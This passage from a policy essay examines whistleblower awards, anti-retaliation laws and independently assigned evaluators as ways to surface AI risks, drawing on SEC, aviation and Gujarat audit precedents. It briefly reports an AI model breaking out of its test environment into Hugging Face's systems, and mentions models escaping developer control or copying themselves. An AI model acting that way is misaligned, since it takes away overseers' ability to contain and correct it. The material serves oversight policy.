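In 2010, Congress created a similar programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Whistleblowers give the SEC original information rather than suing anyone themselves, and can stay anonymous if they have a lawyer. They can claim an award if the information leads to a case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The SEC sets the award at 10–30% of the money collected, based on how much the information helped and whether the whistleblower waited too long to report or took part in the wrongdoing.

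In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received 24,980 tips, more than half of them from two people, and awarded $255 million to 47 individuals. That is an average of $5.4 million each, though a few large awards account for much of the total. Because cases usually take years, most of the awards came from earlier tips.

These rules could exclude some of the people who know most about AI risks. The SEC generally doesn't pay compliance staff or auditors for what they learn through their work, with exceptions such as when they reported the problem internally and then waited 120 days. A developer's safety evaluators might face the same restriction if checking compliance is their main duty.

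Companies can't lawfully make employees give up their right to an SEC award. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made employees waive that right. In 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had required staff to do the same.

### Why an award needs a violation

An award set as a share of a fine depends on there being a fine. Suppose the developer in the earlier example releases its model despite the red-team lead's 20% forecast. If no law forbids the release, the authorities can't impose a sanction, so the lead's 30% share is worth nothing. The lead might have a claim if the developer had told investors that its tests found no serious risk. But the violation would then be the false statement, and the developer could avoid it by describing the risk accurately while still releasing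 the same model.

US law already prohibits private companies from deceiving investors. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares, with raising more than $700 million through fraud. Whistleblowers can check more at a listed company because it must publish regular reports, describe the main risks to its business and maintain procedures for getting important information into those reports. An insider can compare these statements with internal test results. More investors may also lose money if a statement is false, which can lead to larger sanctions.

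A public listing still doesn't oblige a developer to make its models safe or to publish every worrying test. The information has to matter to a reasonable investor, and a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people might matter less than a lost contract. Forecasts are especially hard to use in a fraud case. An executive who sincerely believes that a risk is 5% has not committed fraud just because the red-team lead believes it is 20%. But it could be misleading to say that the 5% figure came from tests that suggested a higher risk.

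The sanctions may also be too small to qualify for an award. In 2024, in its first cases against investment firms that exaggerated their use of AI, the SEC fined one firm $225,000 and another $175,000. Both fines were far below the $1 million in sanctions required.

The False Claims Act may be more useful where developers sell to the government. In 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with weak cybersecurity while claiming they met the required standards. A former employee received $1.9 million. The government maintained that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had hacked the machines. An AI developer that misdescribed its safety tests in a government contract could face a similar case before any incident.

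### Do awards bring out information?

The best-known evidence comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), who traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed more of them than auditors or the SEC did. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can therefore use the False Claims Act, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

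Health care differs from other industries in more than its awards, so the whole gap can't be attributed to money. False bills, for instance, leave records that many employees can see. The study also covers only frauds that somebody eventually exposed. Still, its findings fit the idea that a large award persuades some people to come forward who would otherwise have kept quiet.

Other research has examined whether companies behave better when insiders can earn awards. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied False Claims Act cases against companies that had overcharged Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Settlements of $1.9 billion were followed by savings of nearly $19 billion, because other providers also stopped billing for the disputed treatments. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that the SEC programme newly exposed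 to whistleblower awards with companies that similar state laws already covered. They estimate that the programme reduced accounting fraud by 12–22%.

After studying the US programmes, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told Parliament in 2014 that they had found no empirical evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports. Most of the SEC's large awards, and the two studies of deterrence, came later.

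All of this evidence concerns fraud, where investigators can compare an invoice or accounts with what happened. It applies quite well to cases where an AI developer falsifies a test result or hides an incident it has to report, but much less well to cases where an employee thinks a lawful release is reckless.

### Proposals for AI awards

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which US senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines for smuggling advanced chips used to train AI in breach of export controls. Its supporters argue that the government has too few inspectors to follow shipments through chains of foreign resellers, while people inside those companies know where the chips went. The bill covers a clear violation, but it would pay nothing to someone who reports a dangerous model trained on legally bought chips.

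A legislature could attach awards to safety rules instead. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes it a violation for a large frontier developer to break its own published safety framework. An award under such a law could reward someone for reporting a skipped test, which a bounty does not cover. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, far less than the $1.7 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked. A single violation would not meet the SEC's threshold for paying an award. Developers might also respond by making their frameworks vaguer and therefore harder to violate.

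The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a general-purpose AI developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The act doesn't offer awards, but an award of 10% of that fine would be €60 million. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for each confirmed violation, so that the award wouldn't depend on the size of the fine.

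Private donors could pay for evidence of dangers that don't involve breaking the law. The forum post on bounties mentions a suggestion that organizations offer large sums to people who expose major risks inside AI companies, such as a developer building highly autonomous systems without proper regard for safety. It also suggests prizes for showing, in a controlled setting, that a feared behaviour is possible, such as a model copying itself and continuing to run without human help.

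Outside researchers could compete for the second kind of prize without revealing anyone's secrets, but the first kind would put insiders at legal risk. US trade secret law protects people who confidentially tell the government or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't protect someone who sells a charitable donor evidence of a danger that breaks no law. The developer could sue the employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement and perhaps sue the donor for encouraging the breach. A donor also has no power to demand documents or question staff, so it would often struggle to confirm the report before paying.

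Public awards have a different practical weakness, which is that an investigation can take years, while a developer may decide on a release within weeks. The prospect of an award may prompt someone to report the risk to an authority in time, but the authority can stop the release only if the law gives it that power.

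## The case for protecting reporters instead of paying them

Whistleblower awards pay for evidence of broken laws, but an AI employee may want to report a danger that is legal. Supporters of protection argue that most such employees already want to warn someone, even without an award, but stay silent because speaking up could harm them. The remedy is then to reduce that risk by punishing retaliation, voiding gag clauses and letting people report anonymously.

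### Why lowering the cost might be enough

None of the requests in the Right to Warn letter was for money. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to be free to criticise OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns on AI policy. Senator Chuck Grassley, who sponsored the main US bill to protect them, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that too many AI workers "feel they're unable to speak up when they see something wrong."

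Even people who receive an award often don't set out to get one. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page on company whistleblowing policies, cites a 2021 report in which the SEC said that three quarters of its award recipients had first raised the problem inside their own company. That doesn't prove they would have gone to the SEC without the prospect of an award.

The red-team lead from the earlier example shows how the argument works. Suppose the lead would give up $250,000 to have a clear conscience about the release. An honest warning costs the lead the $50,000 from an on-time release and carries a 20% chance of losing a job and unvested shares worth $1.5 million. The expected cost is

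50,000 + 20% × 1,500,000 = $350,000

so the lead stays silent. A payment of just over $100,000 for the warning would change that. So would protection that halved the chance of retaliation, because the expected cost would fall to $200,000. But an employee who was about to leave anyway, and had nothing real to report, could also try to collect the payment. Protection offers that person nothing.

The argument fails for a lead with no such conscience. Even perfect protection would leave the $50,000 loss in place, so that lead would still report 9%.

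### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

The best-known system built on protection is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

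The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead.

A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened on a form and sends it to NASA, with contact details on a separate strip.
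2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of the report. It then removes names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database.
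4. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the reporter can show it the strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence.

The fourth step applies only if the reporter sent the form within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it, the violation was unintentional, and the FAA had not found the same person in violation during the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot can't use the system to excuse recklessness, but has good reason to report an honest mistake quickly.

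NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The alerts and the database have helped airlines and regulators find confusing charts, procedures and cockpit controls. The system's effect on accident numbers is much harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

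The reports are also a biased sample. Most come from pilots, who have the most to gain from the immunity. Pilots have more reason to report straying from an assigned altitude, which a controller may have seen on radar, than an error that left no trace. NASA doesn't verify the accounts and warns users that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. An AI developer could use a similar database to discover new kinds of failure, but not to tell whether the chance of one is 2% or 20%.

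### What an AI version would need

Immunity from government penalties would be worth little to AI employees, who, unlike pilots, have no licence to lose and mostly fear their employer rather than a regulator. Many US airlines run a second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, that is closer to what AI employees need. Representatives of the airline, the FAA and usually the airline employees' union review each report together. If they accept it, the airline generally promises not to discipline the person who sent it. An AI developer could make the same promise to an engineer who admits to having skipped a test.

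Anonymising reports would also be harder. Thousands of pilots may fly the same route, while METR tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model. If one of them described that model's behaviour to a neutral body, the developer could probably guess who it was. The neutral body could wait for several reports of the same problem, but the developer might release the model first.

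### California, the European Union and Congress

Existing laws protect people who report AI risks mainly by letting them sue an employer that retaliates. California's *SB 53* has applied since January 2026. The EU's AI Act extends the general 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, and this protection took effect in August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be the first US federal law of this kind written for AI.

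| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All employees who report breaches of SB 53; only staff with responsibility for critical safety risks if no law was broken | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, and staff of contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
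| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Where they can report | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
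| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation, lawyers' fees | Temporary relief during a case, compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages |

SB 53 covers warnings about dangers that break no law only if the risk is catastrophic. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done something specific, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law could cover the red-team lead's warning about an attack that would injure 60 people, but if the attack would injure 30, the lead would need to point to a violation, such as the company breaking its own published safety framework.

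It's also unclear which employees can use the provision on catastrophic risks. It applies to staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, a definition that LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as ambiguous. A red-team lead probably qualifies, but an engineer who notices a danger while speeding up the same model may not. Contractors don't qualify. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among the late changes to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that such amendments had weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

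SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the reporter every month and tell its directors and officers about reports every quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, considers the secure channel and the duty to inform employees of their rights a step forward but finds the law inadequate overall.

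Developers must separately report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The law exempts these reports, and those from whistleblowers, from public-records requests, and the state will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. Like NASA's system, the law protects confidentiality, but whistleblowers' reports go to the attorney general, who can sue the company. This suits someone who suspects wrongdoing but gives an engineer who wants to report their own mistake less reason to trust the system.

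Other states have started to copy California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and lists how California sorts incident reports among the early choices that will shape its oversight for years. A state that receives many trivial reports and a few urgent ones will need people who can tell them apart, as NASA's analysts do.

To be protected in Europe, a reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law. This can cover reports of serious risks, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce them. Ignoring the lead's 20% forecast could therefore be a breach. A report about a lawful release that the lead merely considers reckless would not be protected.

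The AI Office, which enforces the Act against these developers, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Directive also protects people who go to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But an employee in San Francisco who used the channel would have trouble enforcing European rights against a dismissal in California.

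The proposed federal Act would protect some warnings that California's law leaves out. Sayidali and colleagues point out that US government employees have for decades been able to report a "substantial and specific danger", and that courts have not required them to foresee a catastrophe. They give the example of an employee who warned the government that an OpenAI model could break out of its test environment, as one did when it reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would protect that person.

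The Act has progressed slowly. It went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, listed no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. If the protections don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

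### Evaluators, shares and visas

In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, published *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), a detailed review of the federal bill. The review supports the bill but argues that it would not cover some of the people who know most.

The clearest case is researchers at an outside evaluator, who may see that a developer reported only its favourable test results or designed a test to make a model look less capable. They work for the evaluator, which may have no paid contract with the developer. On a plain reading, the bill wouldn't protect them from the developer they want to report. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including whole organisations. They would also extend the ban on retaliation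 to any company that can influence the reporter's work through a contract.

There are precedents for widening the definition of who is protected. Congress extended whistleblower protection to the staff of federal contractors in 2013, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that a law against fraud at listed companies also protects their contractors' employees. Narrow definitions had limited that law's reach. Two of its sponsors complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. But METR mainly worries about losing access to models. Even under a wider definition, it would have to show that a developer ended a voluntary partnership because of a critical report and not for some ordinary reason.

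For employees, much of the loss may be in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. The bill provides double back pay, but courts haven't settled whether that includes unvested shares. If half of the engineer's pay is equity and a court counts only the cash half, double back pay for a year out of work comes to $557,000. That replaces the year's lost pay but leaves nothing for later years' shares if the engineer never returns. Gitau and colleagues want the law to name equity explicitly.

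Some employees could also lose the right to live in the United States because their employer sponsors their visas. A payment after a long case does little for someone who has already had to leave. The proposed fix would let these employees stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while their complaint is pending.

The bill's wording on dangers also requires a reporter to show both that the danger existed and that the company failed "to appropriately respond". A developer that held one meeting about the lead's forecast could argue that it had responded, and that the law therefore didn't protect the lead. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase.

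### Company whistleblowing policies

Most people report a problem inside their company first, so the company's rules may matter more than the law. Of the six developers that AIWI rated, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy by mid-2025, and it did so after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had not. None of the six published figures on how many reports they received or what happened to the people who made them.

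Later that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked several developers about their policies. Anthropic still kept its policy private but expected to publish more soon. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and said it also had internal policies. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
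|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers safety concerns that break no rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allows anonymous reports | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, without specified safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards |
| Protects reports to outsiders | Yes, in its own view | Only to a regulator | Yes | Yes |

These are the companies' own answers, and some offer less protection than they appear to. OpenAI chose the option for broad protection of outside reports, including those to journalists and civil-society groups, but added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. OpenAI and xAI set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Google DeepMind said its staff could go to regulators if the company missed its deadlines. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had confidentiality or similar clauses that could restrict public disclosure,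 but not reports to regulators. Anthropic said it used no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

A good policy doesn't help people who have never heard of it or don't trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. AIWI gives no percentage, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. If so, a company could easily fix that.

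Internal reporting may also help companies. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Still, it suggests that a developer shouldn't treat a low number of reports as a sign of safety.

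### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Many people test released models without working for the developer or an evaluator, so employment law can't protect them. The developer can close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, and the testers may fear a lawsuit under anti-hacking or copyright law. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer such researchers two *safe harbours*, or promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules. The legal one is a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. An independent body such as a university could decide who qualified for the technical one, since a developer might otherwise offer access only to researchers it expected to be friendly.

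Security researchers already have some protection of this kind. Many software companies promise not to sue them, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. But these protections mostly concern breaking into computers, so they don't clearly cover someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

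In 2025 Longpre and a larger group also proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, and a centre to pass reports to every developer that might be affected. The same attack often works on several companies' models, so without such a centre a researcher might warn one developer and leave the others exposed, much as United's warning never reached TWA.

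### Protection that comes too late

The main objection to all these laws is that they help people after the damage is done. An employee who wins a retaliation case may have spent years without a salary, and other employers may avoid hiring someone known for suing. Retaliation is also difficult to prove, as in the disputed firing of the OpenAI safety executive who had opposed a launch. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes the same problem in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

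Supporters of protection reply that a law can change who has to prove what. Under the federal bill, an employee must show only that the report contributed to the punishment, not that it was the main reason. European law goes further. Once employees show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. California has a similar presumption for many workplace reports if the punishment comes within 90 days, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt it. The executive lost her job within weeks of objecting, so if such a rule had covered her objection, OpenAI would have had to justify the dismissal.

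A 90-day presumption of retaliation has drawbacks. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a weak report to gain protection, as some participants have done in laboratory experiments. An employer could also wait until the 90 days have passed to retaliate.

Other measures take effect earlier. SB 53 lets courts order an employer to keep someone in their job while the case continues, which the federal bill does not yet provide for. Lawmakers can also ban gag clauses outright. The federal bill stops a company from enforcing such a clause against someone who has made a protected report, but an employee who believes the clause is valid may never report. SB 53 bars developers from adopting contracts that prevent protected reports, and the SEC has a similar rule for whistleblowers who report to it.

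None of this protects against the milder kinds of retaliation that Barnes described. A respondent to AIWI's survey expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. An employee can hardly sue over a dull assignment or a missed invitation. Anonymity is a better defence than a lawsuit in those cases, because an employer can't punish someone it can't identify. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information, so they can find out whether a worry is serious before taking any of these risks.

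## The case for evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays

A law against retaliation does little to protect an outside evaluator if the developer can hire someone else next year. Under the last of the six designs, a body other than the developer picks the evaluator, pays the same fee whatever the report contains, and awards the next contract without regard to who liked the last report. Nobody has to set a price for individual forecasts or findings.

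Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $400,000 a year from one developer. The developer renews the contract 90% of the time after a reassuring report and 50% of the time after an alarming one. An alarming report then costs the evaluator an average of $160,000 in the next year alone. Apollo Research's rule that its fee never depends on the result doesn't prevent this loss, because the lost profit would come from a future contract. If a lottery decides who gets that contract, the evaluator is equally likely to get it after either report.

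The lottery removes the financial penalty for honesty but doesn't reward it. An evaluator on a flat fee still earns the most per hour by doing very little work and writing a plausible report, so someone also has to check the evaluators' work. The best evidence for combining a lottery with such checks comes from pollution audits in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Normally, a factory of the kind studied hires and pays a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules look strict because audit teams need a new certificate every two years, a firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator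 can strike off auditors who file false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards achieved little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

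Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
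3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

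Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that were under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
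| All readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system and roughly 5% under the new one, a reduction of about 80%. Those who cheated had mostly invented readings slightly under the limit, which attract less attention than very low ones.

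In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

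### Which parts of the reform worked

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the new incentives and not just from recruiting more honest auditors.

The effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks can't be separated, because every plant in the new system got all of them at once. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it helped too, but they had no randomly chosen group without it for comparison. The figures in the table come from the last season of the second year, when the bonus was in force. An AI developer that adopted only the flat fee would have no reason to expect an 80% reduction in false reports.

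Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe on top of the fee. Re-checks alone are a weak deterrent if auditors still get more work by being known as lenient. Random assignment alone won't produce accurate readings if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking them.

The results carry over best to findings that a second team can reproduce. The engineering colleges could return to the same chimney soon after the audit and repeat the measurement with the same kind of instrument. A second evaluator can similarly rerun an attack on a saved copy of a model, but has no comparable way to check the red-team lead's 20% forecast.

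### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the company that issues a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating, so the agency has a reason to please that company.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest a rating agency's business interests affect its ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, bundles of loans that lost investors huge sums in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team assessed these bundles more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and an agency that investors pay. The ratings differed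 more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Neither study was an experiment, and two agencies may disagree because they use different methods. But different methods wouldn't obviously make them disagree more when more business is at stake.

American reforms have mostly regulated this arrangement instead of replacing it. In 2002 Congress placed the auditors of listed companies under a new oversight body. Three former SEC chairmen had recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to upfront payment. That makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party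 auditors.

### How AI developers use outside evaluators

In late 2026, frontier developers still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic offers them more access than most developers do. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with several other organizations. It wants evaluators to own none of its shares and not to depend on it financially.

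The evaluators are funded differently. METR, which charges developers nothing, raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better.

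METR publishes the results of its own assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive information. METR still has more freedom than OpenAI's sample contract gives outside testers.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. The companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee receive everyone's reports and make sure problems get fixed.

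The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. A signatory can therefore still choose, pay and replace its auditor. Gujarat's old system was stricter, with compulsory audits and certified auditors, yet it produced false readings on a large scale. The board committee helps because an auditor can report to it without going through the managers responsible for a launch. But the committee's members also answer to shareholders, who may want the launch too.

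### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study METR published in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

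Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's verdict and roughly what is missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

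METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

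The public wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it understated how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Nobody without the private report could have noticed this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. One figure just under a round number proves little about anyone's motives, whereas the researchers in Gujarat had hundreds of readings and could compare them with the re-checks.

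### Pooled fees and random assignment

An AI version of the Gujarat reform would need an organization that developers don't control, such as a government agency. Developers would pay into a common fund according to a fixed formula, perhaps based on how much computing power they use. The organization would certify evaluators, assign them by lottery for a fixed term and pay them a flat fee. It could hold a separate lottery for each specialty, so that a question about biological weapons doesn't go to an expert on software agents.

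An evaluator funded by grants doesn't have to please developers, but it may attract more money by finding something alarming. The fund would also reduce this incentive, because an evaluator paid from a fixed levy would receive the same amount whatever it found.

Legislatures could build on existing laws, for example by keeping the yearly outside audit that Illinois requires under SB 315 but letting a public body choose the auditor.

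Random assignment also works with a short list of evaluators, although less well. If there were only three, each could expect to be assigned to the same developer again soon, and the developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. But the developer couldn't reward a lenient report with the next contract, which is the main thing random assignment needs to prevent.

### Re-checks by lottery

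It would be impractical to repeat every eleven-week assessment. Gujarat's re-checkers repeated only a fifth of the readings, but auditors didn't know which ones, so they had a reason to be careful with all of them. With AI developers, there may be only a few major reports a year, so it would be better to re-check a random sample of claims within each report than to pick whole reports.

Suppose a report makes 100 specific claims, such as that a safeguard blocked a certain attack or that a monitoring system covered every test. A lottery picks 20 of them for a second team to check. If five of the 100 are false, the second team has a 68% chance of drawing at least one of those five. The lottery takes place after the evaluator submits the report, because an evaluator who knew which claims would be checked could neglect the rest. The organizer could also plant flaws to see whether the evaluator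 reports them.

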